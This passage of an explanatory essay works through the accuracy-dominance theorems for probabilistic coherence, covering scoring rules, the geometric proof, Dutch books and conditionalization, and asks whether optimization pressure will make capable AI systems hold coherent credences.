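# Do accuracy-dominance results predict that capable AI systems will hold coherent credences?

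## What is being predicted, and what do its terms mean?

Accuracy-dominance theorems are mathematical results about how far degrees of confidence are from the truth. For example, an AI system might give a probability of 0.6 to "it will rain tomorrow" and, in answer to a separate question, 0.6 to "it will not rain tomorrow". On a common method of scoring forecasts, the system would have scored better by giving 0.5 to each, whether or not it rains. The theorems extend this result to any finite number of related propositions. Under certain scoring methods, every set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability theory has an alternative that follows them and scores better in every possible situation.

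The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti began the study of accuracy dominance, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce built on his mathematics to argue that rational people follow the probability axioms. Some writers on AI use related results to predict that capable AI systems will in fact follow the axioms, because whatever makes a system capable also tends to remove habits that harm it and bring no benefit.

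### Credences and coherence

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives two axioms for credences over a finite set of propositions that includes the negations and combinations of its members. The first is that a tautology gets credence 1 and a contradiction gets 0. The second is that if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence in "one or the other" equals the sum of the credences in each. "It will rain or it will not rain" is a tautology whose two halves cannot both be true, so the credences in the halves must add up to 1. The weather system's credences violate the axioms because they add up to 1.2.

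An equivalent definition is easier to work with. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) call a set of credences coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Such a distribution gives each way things could turn out a weight of 0 or more, with the weights adding up to 1. The credence in each proposition must equal the total weight of the possibilities in which that proposition is true. The weather system's credences fail this test because rain and dry weather would each need a weight of 0.6, which adds up to more than 1. The definition applies to any finite list of propositions, so we can use it without asking a person or a machine about everything.

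Coherence is a property of a set of credences. A credence of 0.6 in rain is fine on its own, and so is a credence of 0.6 in no rain, but holding both is incoherent. Incoherence can also involve propositions that aren't negations of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives an example about a die. Six is even, so anyone more confident that the die will land on six than that it will land on an even number has incoherent credences.

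### Scoring rules and dominance

A scoring rule is a function that assigns a penalty to a credence once the truth is known. Lower scores are better, although some papers reverse the scale (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Two common rules are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Glenn Brier introduced it in 1950 because he wanted a rule that dishonest forecasters could not game. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is the credence if the proposition is true and 1 minus the credence if it is false.

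A credence of 0.6 in a true proposition receives a penalty of 0.16 under the Brier score and about 0.51 under the log score, using natural logarithms. If the proposition is false, the penalties are 0.36 and about 0.92. Certainty in a falsehood receives a penalty of 1 under the Brier score and an infinite penalty under the log score. Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that the expected penalty, calculated from any probability function, is lower for that function's own credences than for any others.

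The score for a set of credences is the sum of their penalties. If it rains, the weather system's penalties are 0.16 for its 0.6 credence in rain and 0.36 for its 0.6 credence in no rain, for a total of 0.52. If it stays dry, the two penalties swap and the total is still 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.50 in either case. On the log score the totals are about 1.43 and 1.39, so the even split has the lower penalty there too.

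A set of credences is dominated when a single rival set scores better in every possible situation. Credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain score worse than complete confidence in rain if it rains, and worse than complete confidence in dry weather if it does not, but they are undominated because no single alternative beats them in both cases. Most coherent alternatives also fail to dominate the weather system's 0.6 and 0.6. For example, credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain receive a Brier penalty of 0.18 on a wet day and 0.98 on a dry one, so they do better only if it rains. The only coherent pairs that do better on the Brier score whatever the weather are those with a credence in rain between roughly 0.49 and 0.51.

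Predd and colleagues work through a case with two events, one of which includes the other. In a weather version of the case, the events are rain tomorrow morning and rain at any time tomorrow. One forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, which is coherent. Another gives them 0.95 and 0.55, which is incoherent because rain tomorrow morning can't be more likely than rain at any time tomorrow.

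| What happens | Brier penalty, coherent forecast (0.6 and 0.9) | Brier penalty, incoherent forecast (0.95 and 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in the morning | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| Rain, but only later in the day | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| No rain all day | 1.17 | 1.205 |

The coherent forecast scores better in every row, but by just 0.035 in two of them, and the even split scored only 0.02 better than the weather system. Dominance guarantees a better score in every case, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum improvement.

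An older, similar argument for coherence uses money. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not, and treats these credences as fair prices for bets. They will pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and another $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. The tickets cost $120 together and pay out $100, a certain loss of $20. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* records a common complaint that the argument gives only a practical reason for coherence and does not explain what is wrong with the opinions as opinions. Accuracy arguments try to explain this. They may also suit AI better in one respect, because a language model's training consists largely of penalties for predictions, while the model need never place a bet.

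### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Accuracy is closeness to the truth, as measured by a scoring rule. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, as when events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Both are easy to confuse with coherence, but credences can do well on any one of the three and badly on another.

A forecaster who is certain of a falsehood can still be coherent. Credence 1 in rain and 0 in no rain are coherent because a probability distribution that puts all its weight on rain produces both numbers. If the day is dry, they get a Brier score of 2, the worst possible total for two propositions, while the incoherent credences 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.52. No rival dominates the coherent pair, because it scores a perfect 0 if it rains. So although each incoherent set of credences has some coherent rival that is sure to beat it, many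 other coherent sets can score much worse than it on a particular day.

Coherence also doesn't determine how to respond to evidence. Suppose two people with coherent credences see a hundred ravens, all black. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one may become more confident that the next raven will be black and the other less confident, depending on their initial credences, without either violating the probability axioms.

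A credence can be calibrated without being accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin that lands heads on its first toss and tails on the next 999. A credence of 0.001 in heads on the first toss is exactly calibrated, since one in a thousand propositions of that kind is true, but it is almost as far from the truth as a credence can be. A credence of 0.993 would be badly calibrated but far more accurate.

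A system can be calibrated without being coherent, though examples are somewhat contrived. Suppose that half of all days start damp, with rain following on 70% of them, and half start bright, with rain following on 30%. A system gives "it will rain" a credence of 0.7 on damp days and 0.3 on bright ones, and gives "it will not rain" a credence of 0.5 every day. Its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and its 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time. Its 50% forecasts come true half the time, because dry weather follows on 30% of damp days and 70% of bright ones. The system is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its two credences add up to 1.2 on damp days and 0.8 on bright ones, whereas coherence requires them to add up to 1.

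In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) notes that language models can be well calibrated on many events but incoherent, or coherent but poorly calibrated. He adds that an investigator can check coherence from the answers alone, but needs to know the outcomes to measure calibration and accuracy. A forecaster with credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood would be accurate, calibrated and coherent. Real forecasters fall well short of this, and a good record on one of these properties does not establish that they have the others.

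### The prediction and its three steps

The prediction is that capable AI systems will hold coherent credences, because strong optimization has shaped them. A more cautious version allows for lapses and claims only that people will not be able to identify any large lapse in advance.

Both versions appear in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that strong, general optimization will remove a behavior when there is a clearly better alternative that takes little computation. Most of his examples are about preferences, such as an agent that pays for taxi rides around a circle of cities and ends up where it began. For probabilities, he cites Dutch books. The accuracy version of the argument replaces the lost money in these examples with a scoring penalty. "Optimization pressure" means any process that changes a system toward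 better scores, such as training, selection among models, or the system's revision of itself.

Much of the published debate is about preferences, particularly whether advanced AI will act as if maximizing a utility function. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against the claim that it will. Despite its title, the essay does not dispute the results about credences. Its author accepts that Dutch book arguments constrain credences but objects that they do not constrain preferences. A prediction about credences could therefore hold even if the one about utility functions failed.

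The argument from the theorems to the prediction has three steps:

1. Incoherent credences are dominated.
2. AI systems have credences, and training scores them in the way the theorems assume.
3. Optimization pressure removes what is dominated.

Accuracy-dominance results prove that incoherent credences are dominated when the scoring rule meets the proof's conditions. They do not prove that AI systems have credences. Researchers obtain probabilities from a language model by asking it to state a number, taking the probability it assigns to a token such as "yes", or training a probe on its internal activations. These readouts can disagree. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the probabilities violated the rule that a claim and its negation must sum to 1. The violation was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities in words and 0.293 when they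 came from the first token of its answer. Anyone who calls the model's credences coherent or incoherent therefore has to specify which readout's probabilities count as its credences.

Language models learn from text by minimizing a log score on their predictions of the next token. A log score seems to be what the theorems need, but this one does not directly penalize inaccurate credences in propositions such as "it will rain". *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that nobody explicitly trains these models to keep one coherent system of probabilities over propositions.

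A better alternative can exist without anything moving a system toward it. For incoherence to be removed, some process has to find the alternative, and the gain has to be worth the effort, so margins such as 0.02 and 0.035 may matter.

A failure at any of these points would remove one reason for the prediction without making it false, because systems could become coherent for other reasons. Andrews, for instance, proposes measuring how badly a Dutch book could exploit a model's stated probabilities and using the result as a training penalty. If a system became coherent this way, it would be because its developers aimed for coherence. The prediction is the more ambitious claim that coherence will emerge from pressure toward capability in general.

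### What systems ought to do and what they will do

Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences are coherent. It is a claim about how credences ought to be, and the philosophical argument for it needs a normative premise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, that premise is roughly that rationality forbids choosing an option when an undominated alternative is better in every possible situation. Together with a theorem about scoring, this premise implies probabilism. The prediction about AI keeps the theorem but replaces the normative premise with an empirical one about what optimization removes, which the mathematics does not support.

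*There are no coherence theorems* identifies the same shift in arguments about preferences. Authors outside AI safety usually conclude that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom, while those in the field conclude that sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) objects that an agent will not necessarily lack a trait just because the trait leaves it open to loss. Likewise, a system can have incoherent credences, and be less accurate as a result, for as long as nothing both detects the incoherence and can correct it.

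An incoherent model therefore counts against the prediction but not against probabilism, since people and machines can fall short of a norm without refuting it. There are many such models. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on one law of probability and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold among them. A defender of the prediction can reasonably reply that none of the seven is capable enough yet, but without a stated threshold for "capable enough", that reply would excuse any result. A graded version of the prediction, that incoherence should shrink as optimization pressure grows, is testable.

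## What do the accuracy-dominance theorems prove?

The first step in the prediction is that incoherent credences are dominated, and it is the only step that can be proved mathematically. De Finetti proved it for the Brier score. Later writers extended his result to many other scores and interpreted the penalties as distance from the truth instead of lost money.

### From de Finetti to Joyce

De Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage studied a game that reveals how confident a person is. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) describes a version in which a miser who cares only about money receives a dollar and names a number for each proposition on a list. When the truth comes out, she repays a part of the dollar set by a scoring rule. Suppose the rule is the average of the Brier penalties. A miser who names 0.6 for a proposition and 0.2 for its negation repays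 10 cents if the proposition is true and 50 cents if it is false. With 0.7 and 0.3, she would repay 9 cents or 49 cents, a penny less in either case. De Finetti proved that every incoherent list of numbers has a coherent alternative that costs less whatever happens.

Savage's main contribution was a general recipe for strictly proper scores, published in 1971 and later used in the proof. In 1982 the British statistician Dennis Lindley showed that, for a large class of additive scores, including some that are not strictly proper, a fixed formula turns any undominated list of numbers into coherent credences. For example, suppose the penalty is the cube of the distance from the truth, and exactly one of three outcomes must happen. Assigning about 0.41 to each outcome is undominated even though the numbers add up to 1.24, and Lindley's formula converts each 0.41 into 1/3. If the score is strictly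 proper, the formula leaves every number unchanged, so the undominated credences are exactly the coherent ones. Joyce writes in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009) that Lindley mentioned this consequence almost in passing.

Joyce wanted an argument that did not rest on betting, since he shared the complaint that a Dutch book gives only a practical reason for coherence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had defended betting arguments by saying that the lost money only dramatizes the real fault, which is that people with incoherent credences value the same prospect differently depending on its description. Joyce accepted this reading but replied that the inconsistency is then in people's preferences, so the argument still does not explain what is wrong with their beliefs.

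Others had already tried to argue for coherence without appealing to money. Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony argued from calibration. Joyce rejected calibration as a measure of accuracy because credences that are closer to the truth can be worse calibrated, as in the earlier coin example. Roger Rosenkrantz used the Brier score but assumed that rational people minimize their expected inaccuracy. Joyce thought this was circular, because an expectation only makes sense for someone whose credences are already coherent. A dominance argument avoids this problem by comparing penalties case by case, without weighting the cases by probability.

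De Finetti and Savage could choose any scoring rule because their penalties were in money, and someone who wants to keep her money will try to minimize her losses under any rule. Joyce dropped money, so he had to show that his penalties measured inaccuracy. He proposed six conditions on any reasonable measure. One, for example, is that moving a credence toward the truth while the others stay fixed always reduces inaccuracy. He then proved that incoherent credences are dominated on every measure that meets the conditions. Patrick Maher and Allan Gibbard objected to one of the six, a symmetry condition on compromises between equally accurate sets of credences. In 2009 Joyce agreed that the objections had merit and proved a new theorem that doesn't assume this condition, additivity or strict propriety.

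### The theorem

Predd and colleagues published the version that philosophers now usually cite in 2009. It covers any finite list of events and any scoring rule that is strictly proper and continuous, with the total penalty being the sum of the scores for the separate events. The theorem has two halves:

1. If a set of credences is coherent, every other set scores worse than it in at least one possible situation.
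2. If a set of credences is incoherent, some coherent set scores better than it in every possible situation.

The first half of the theorem implies that, of any two different coherent sets of credences, each is more accurate than the other in some possible world. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one coherent set to another. It still holds if each event has its own strictly proper scoring rule, so errors about some events can be penalized more heavily than errors about others.

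### How the proof works

The proof treats credences as points in space. If truth counts as 1 and falsity as 0, a wet day is the point (1, 0), because "it will rain" is true and "it will not rain" is false. A dry day is (0, 1). A probability distribution gives each kind of day a weight, and the matching credences are the weighted average of the two points. The coherent pairs are therefore the points on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The weather system's pair, (0.6, 0.6), is not on that segment.

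De Finetti showed that for any finite list of propositions, too, credences are coherent if and only if they are a weighted average of the points for the possible situations. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the points. In the earlier example about rain in the morning and rain at any time, the possible situations are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the hull is the triangle with those corners. The coherent forecast, (0.6, 0.9), lies inside the triangle, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the three corners, while the incoherent one, (0.95, 0.55), lies outside.

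The next step is to turn penalties into something like distances. Let φ(x) be minus the penalty that a person with credence x expects to receive. Under the Brier score the expected penalty is x(1 − x), so φ(x) = x² − x, which is a U-shaped curve. For any strictly proper score the curve bends upward everywhere, and continuity ensures that it has no corners. Savage's recipe gives the penalty for credence x when the truth value is i:

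s(i, x) = −φ(x) − φ′(x)(i − x)

Here φ′(x) is the slope of the curve at x. The right-hand side is minus the height, at i, of the straight line that touches the curve at x. Since the curve bends upward, this tangent line lies below it everywhere else. The gap between the two at a point y is the Bregman divergence from y to x:

d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

The divergence is 0 when y equals x and positive otherwise. It is not quite a distance, because d(y, x) and d(x, y) can differ. Under the Brier score it is (y − x)², the ordinary squared distance. Under the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory. For several propositions, the total divergence is the sum of the individual divergences. The total penalty for a set of credences is then the divergence from the truth values to the credences, plus an amount that does not depend on the credences. For the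 Brier and log scores, that amount is 0.

Now take an incoherent point c. Exactly one point in the hull has the smallest divergence to c. This is the projection of c, written π. A small step from π toward any other coherent point y stays inside the hull, so it cannot bring the divergence to c below its minimum. From this fact and a little calculus, it follows that

d(y, π) ≤ d(y, c) − d(π, c)

In the Brier case, this inequality is similar to Pythagoras's theorem. The lines from π to c and from π to y meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from y to c is at least the sum of the squared distances from π to c and from π to y.

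The points for the possible situations belong to the hull, so y can be any of them. Moving from c to π therefore lowers the penalty in every situation, by at least d(π, c). That number is positive because c lies outside the hull and π lies in it, which proves the second half of the theorem.

The first half has a shorter proof. Suppose that c is coherent and that some rival's penalty is no higher than c's in any situation. Since c is coherent, it comes from some probability distribution over the situations. The rival's average penalty, weighted by that distribution, is therefore no higher than c's. But under a strictly proper score, c has a lower average penalty, weighted this way, than any other set of credences. The rival must therefore be c itself.

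Scores that can be infinite require extra steps in the proof because the slope of φ has no limit near 0 or 1. Predd and colleagues handle these cases by induction on the number of events. The result is easy to see for someone who is certain of rain and also certain of no rain. They get an infinite log penalty whether or not it rains, whereas credences of 0.5 and 0.5 get a finite one.

### The size of the guaranteed gain

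Under the Brier score, the weather system's credences of (0.6, 0.6) project to (0.5, 0.5). Each credence moves by 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. This is exactly how much better (0.5, 0.5) scores than (0.6, 0.6), whatever the weather.

Switching to the projection can also lower the Brier penalty by more than the guaranteed amount, which is the squared distance between the two forecasts. A forecast of 0.95 for rain in the morning and 0.55 for rain at any time is incoherent, and its projection is (0.75, 0.75), at a squared distance of 0.08. Switching lowers the penalty by exactly 0.08 if it rains in the morning or not at all, but by 0.48 if it rains only later.

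The Brier gain is a squared distance, so it falls quickly as credences approach coherence. If credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.2, the gain available is 0.02, but if they add up to 1.02, it is only 0.0002. This drop matters for whether training would remove small incoherences.

### Why the first half matters

Joyce's 1998 theorem showed only that incoherent credences are dominated, meaning that some rival set of credences is more accurate in every situation. The philosopher Alan Hájek objected that this proves little on its own, because if coherent credences were also dominated, domination would be no reason to be coherent.

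In some choices, every option is dominated. Suppose someone can name any whole number and receive that many dollars. A larger number would always have been better, but they cannot be irrational just for naming a dominated number. Pettigrew (2015), in *Accuracy and the Credence-Belief Connection*, therefore counts a dominated option as irrational only if an undominated option dominates it.

The first half of Predd and colleagues' theorem meets this requirement. Some of the rivals that beat credences of 0.6 and 0.6 are themselves beaten. Credences of 0.55 and 0.55, for example, have a Brier penalty of 0.505 whatever the weather, which is lower than 0.52 but higher than the 0.50 penalty for credences of 0.5 and 0.5. No rival is sure to do better than 0.5 and 0.5. Hájek's objection therefore succeeds against the 1998 theorem taken alone but fails against the later one.

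Pettigrew raises a different worry, about people who have outright beliefs as well as credences. His example is Cleo, who has credence 0.7 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would lower her Brier penalty whether or not the proposition is true. But suppose Cleo believes anything in which her credence is above 0.65. She would then lose her belief in the proposition, which is correct if the proposition is true. If outright beliefs also count toward accuracy, her new credences and beliefs together may not be more accurate in every case. The theorem avoids this complication only if credences alone are scored.

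### Which rival is better?

The projection depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a system has credence 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. Its Brier penalty is 0.20 on a wet day and 1.00 on a dry one. The projection under the Brier score is (0.70, 0.30), with penalties of 0.18 and 0.98. The projection under the log score is about (0.71, 0.29), which lowers the log penalty by about 0.049 in either case. But this second pair does not dominate the original under the Brier score, because its penalty on a dry day is about 1.008, compared with 1.00 for the original.

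Joyce uses a method of Gibbard's to construct a third strictly proper rule, which shows how much such rules can differ. It penalizes credence x by (1 − x)³ if the proposition is true and by (3x² − 2x³)/2 if it is false.

| Scoring rule | Projection of (0.8, 0.4) | Coherent pairs that dominate it, by their credence in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (0.70, 0.30) | about 0.684 to 0.707 |
| Log score | (0.71, 0.29) | about 0.693 to 0.717 |
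| Gibbard's method | (0.66, 0.34) | about 0.650 to 0.665 |

The first two ranges overlap, so a pair such as (0.70, 0.30) beats (0.8, 0.4) in both kinds of weather on both the Brier and the log score. The third range overlaps with neither, so no coherent pair beats (0.8, 0.4) in both kinds of weather on all three rules.

Aaron Bronfman objected to Joyce's argument on the basis of this possibility, and Hájek and Franz Huber independently arrived at the same objection. If several scores are reasonable and each recommends a different rival, any particular move toward coherence may be a loss on one of them. Joyce illustrates this with two theories of human well-being. On one theory, people in Boston would be better off in Sydney but worse off in Coober Pedy, a small Australian mining town. On the other, they would be better off in Coober Pedy but worse off in Sydney. Both theories imply that somewhere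 in Australia is better than Boston, but it does not follow that a Bostonian should move to Australia.

Joyce answers that the objection works only if there is no fact about which score is correct. If a single score is right in a given context, incoherent credences are dominated on that score, even if nobody knows which score that is. He thinks the Brier score is often a good choice for judging pure accuracy. His reply seems stronger for the prediction about AI than for human rationality, because a training process applies some definite score, whether or not it is the correct measure of accuracy. A mixture of scores need not be a problem either, because the sum of two strictly proper, continuous scores is also strictly proper and continuous. The theorem therefore guarantees that incoherent credences have a rival that is better on the total. But the theorem supports the prediction only if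 training does score credences in this way.

Even under a single scoring rule, a dominating rival may be the wrong replacement. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses an example from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and he has credence 0.2 in heads and also 0.2 in tails. His Brier penalty is 0.68 however the coin lands. Credences of 0.5 in each would reduce it to 0.50, but his credence in heads would no longer match the chance he knows. The same is true of every rival that dominates his credences.

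Joyce advises Joshua to adopt 0.2 and 0.8. If the coin lands heads, these credences have a penalty of 1.28, so they do not dominate the ones he has. But if it lands tails, the penalty is 0.08, and the average penalty, weighted by the coin's chances, is 0.32. Joshua can tell from domination that his credences have a fault, but he needs his evidence to know how to repair them. Training on many such coins would presumably favor 0.2 and 0.8 as well, because training rewards low average penalties and does not require a guaranteed improvement.

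### The link with Dutch books

De Finetti also proved that people who use their credences as betting prices are open to a Dutch book if and only if those credences are incoherent. Konek notes that credences therefore avoid a sure loss exactly when they avoid Brier dominance.

The geometry of projection connects the two defects. The weather system's credences differ from their Brier projection by 0.1 for rain and 0.1 for no rain, and a Dutch book against the system can use these differences as payouts in dollars. The bets are smaller versions of the two tickets from the earlier Dutch book. The system pays 12 cents for them and gets back 10, whether or not it rains. Its certain loss of $0.02 numerically matches the Brier gain of 0.02 from moving to the projection.

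For the forecast of 0.95 and 0.55, the differences from the projection are +0.2 and −0.2, and a negative number means the forecaster sells the ticket. The forecaster pays 19 cents for a ticket worth 20 cents if it rains in the morning, and sells for 11 cents a ticket worth 20 cents if it rains at any time. The forecaster loses 8 cents if it rains in the morning or not at all, and 28 cents if it rains only later. The guaranteed loss of 8 cents matches the guaranteed Brier gain of 0.08 because, with payouts chosen in this way, the smallest loss always equals the squared distance to the projection.

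Unlike a Dutch book argument, the accuracy argument doesn't require anyone to offer bets. But a bookmaker can make the guaranteed loss as large as they like by raising the stakes, whereas the guaranteed gain in accuracy from switching to coherent credences is fixed for given credences and a given scoring rule.

### Coherence over time

The theorems so far concern credences held at one time. A related result covers how credences should change with new evidence. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, a person who learns E should set their new credence in A to their old credence in "A and E" divided by their old credence in E. For example, suppose a forecaster has credence 0.4 that the barometer will fall overnight and it will rain tomorrow, and 0.1 that the barometer will fall and it will stay dry. Their credence that the barometer will fall is then 0.5. If they learn that it fell, their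 new credence in rain should be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed that planning to conditionalize minimizes expected inaccuracy, calculated from the person's starting credences. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, used dominance instead of expected inaccuracy. They score a strategy made up of starting credences and a plan for what to believe after each possible piece of evidence. A strategy's inaccuracy is the inaccuracy of the starting credences plus that of the credences the plan leads to.

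Suppose the forecaster in the example plans to have credence 0.5 in rain if the barometer falls, when conditionalization requires 0.8. To keep the arithmetic short, we can score only the two starting credences and, if the barometer falls, the later credence in rain. A rival strategy starts with credences of 0.325 and 0.175 and moves to 0.65 in rain if the barometer falls, as conditionalization requires.

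| What happens | Brier penalty, original strategy | Brier penalty, rival strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls, then rain | 0.62 | 0.609 |
| Barometer falls, then dry | 1.22 | 1.209 |
| Barometer does not fall | 0.17 | 0.136 |

Pettigrew and Briggs prove the general result for strictly proper, continuous, additive scores. Every strategy that violates conditionalization has an alternative that is coherent, follows conditionalization and scores better in every situation. No strategy that is coherent and follows conditionalization has an alternative that scores at least as well in every situation.

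Their conclusion is about the combination of starting credences and plan, and it leaves people free to change their minds about their starting credences. They compare someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind, and sells them to a friend in the afternoon for slightly less. The two decisions together lose money for certain, but each may have been reasonable when the person made it. Similarly, a person who learns E may reasonably decide that their old credences were a poor starting point, and the theorem does not require them to conditionalize credences they have given up.

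## How much depends on continuity, additivity and propriety?

Predd and colleagues' theorem covers scores that are additive, continuous and strictly proper. Later work showed that additivity is unnecessary and that a weaker condition can replace continuity. Strict propriety matters more, because without it incoherent credences can dominate coherent ones. Critics argue that anyone who assumes strict propriety has already assumed that credences should be coherent.

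### Additivity

An additive score gives each proposition a penalty that depends only on that proposition's credence and truth value, then adds up the penalties. This keeps the mathematics simple and suits what Joyce calls atomism, the view that we can judge each credence on its own. Holists think the value of one credence can depend on the others.

In *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, the philosopher of science John Norton points out that adding is only one way to combine errors. Suppose one forecaster has a penalty of 0.1 on each of five propositions, and another has 0.01 on four of them and 0.46 on the fifth. Both totals are 0.5, so an additive score treats the forecasters as equally inaccurate. Someone could reasonably think that one large error is worse than five small ones, or that it is not as bad.

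In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Alexander Pruss describes a case that no additive score handles well. Alice has credence 0.9 that Bob is 77 and 0.1 that he is 78. Darin has credence 0.9 that Bob is 27 and 0.1 that he is 28. They agree about everything else, including every proposition that Bob's age is in some group of two or more ages. If Bob is 76, Alice seems closer to the truth, and if he is 26, Darin does. But the four propositions on which they disagree are false in both cases, so the difference between their total scores is the same in both, and an additive score cannot rank Alice higher in the first case and Darin higher in the second. Alice and Darin are both incoherent. If they were coherent, Alice would be certain that Bob is 76, 77 or 78, Darin would be certain that he is not, and an additive score could include that disagreement.

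The theorem holds without additivity. Pettigrew announced that on any continuous, strictly proper score, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by a coherent one. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss 2021) reports that his proof was flawed, but that Michael Nielsen and Pruss each found a correct one. These proofs need continuity only among coherent credences. Nielsen's also allows some ties in expected score between coherent sets, as long as each coherent set has a strictly better expected score than every incoherent set when its own credences are used to calculate both.

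Additivity does help to establish strict propriety. A score is proper, but not necessarily strictly proper, if someone with coherent credences never expects other credences to do better than their own. For example, a score that always gives a penalty of 0 is proper but useless. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Ben Levinstein proved that a proper score is strictly proper if it is also additive and continuous, and if moving credences toward the truth always lowers the penalty. Pruss showed that without additivity, the other conditions do not guarantee that incoherent credences are dominated.

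### Continuity

Under a continuous score, a slight change in a credence never makes the penalty jump. This seems reasonable, since a forecaster who moves from 0.50 to 0.51 has hardly changed their mind. But Pruss argues that jumps may be justified at some thresholds. If knowledge has a special value and requires a minimum credence, the value of a credence in a truth could jump at that minimum. Complete certainty in a falsehood may also be much worse than near certainty.

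The theorem can fail for a score with thresholds, even if the score is additive and strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster's total penalty is the Brier penalty plus 1 for each credence on the wrong side of 0.5, where a credence of exactly 0.5 counts as high for rain and low for no rain. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain then receive a penalty of 1.52 whether or not it rains, because exactly one of them is on the wrong side. Any coherent pair favors either rain or no rain under this rule. If the other outcome occurs, both credences are on the wrong side and the penalty is at least 2.5. So no coherent pair dominates 0.6 and 0.6.

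Pruss worked out how much continuity the theorem needs. He illustrates the answer with a strictly proper score whose values lie on arcs of two circles. In terms of penalties, it works like this for a coherent forecast of rain and no rain:

1. Divide the credence in what actually happened by the square root of the sum of the squares of the two credences.
2. Subtract the result from 1. This is the spherical score, a standard strictly proper rule.
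3. Add a fine of 1 if the forecast favored the wrong kind of weather. An even split counts as favoring rain.

The fine leaves the score strictly proper, because anyone who thinks rain is more likely expects a smaller fine from favoring rain. The rule covers only coherent credences, so suppose all incoherent ones receive a flat penalty of 1.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
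|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.17 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 1.31 | 0.28 |
| Any incoherent pair | 1 | 1 |

Coherent forecasters expect a penalty of at most about 0.79 for their own credences, which is less than the flat penalty for an incoherent pair. But every coherent pair gets a penalty of at least 1.29 in one of the two weather outcomes, which is more than the flat penalty, so no coherent pair dominates an incoherent one. The flat penalty is artificial, but it is compatible with strict propriety, so strict propriety alone is not enough for the theorem.

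Pruss's condition rules out gaps like the one in this table. If we plot each coherent pair's two possible penalties as a point, the Brier score gives an unbroken curve, but the two-circle score gives a curve with a break between about (0.29, 1.29) and (1.29, 0.29). A straight line across the break passes through (0.79, 0.79), where both penalties would be lower than the incoherent pair's (1, 1), but no coherent pair has penalties near that point.

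The condition for any number of outcomes concerns the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Every point on the shape's low-penalty side must have actual scores arbitrarily close to it. Pruss proves that if all penalties for coherent credences are finite, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that incoherent credences are dominated, whatever penalties they receive, provided that every coherent set of credences gives them a higher expected penalty than it gives itself. Scores with infinite penalties need a further condition.

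The dominance result still holds for some discontinuous scores. For example, we can change the Brier score so that coherent forecasters receive an infinite penalty if they gave probability 0 to the outcome that occurred. Every incoherent set of credences still has a coherent rival that dominates it, because at least one of its dominating rivals under the ordinary Brier score gives every outcome a positive probability and so avoids the penalty.

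### Strict propriety

Paul Horwich and Patrick Maher have defended the absolute difference between a credence and the truth value as a measure of inaccuracy. This penalty looks natural but is not strictly proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* considers three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Whichever outcome occurs, credences of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) have a total penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Credences of (0, 0, 0) are incoherent but always have a total penalty of 1, so they dominate the coherent set.

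A forecaster can arrive at (0, 0, 0) by minimizing her expected penalty one proposition at a time. If she thinks a proposition has probability p, the expected penalty for a credence of x is

p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x

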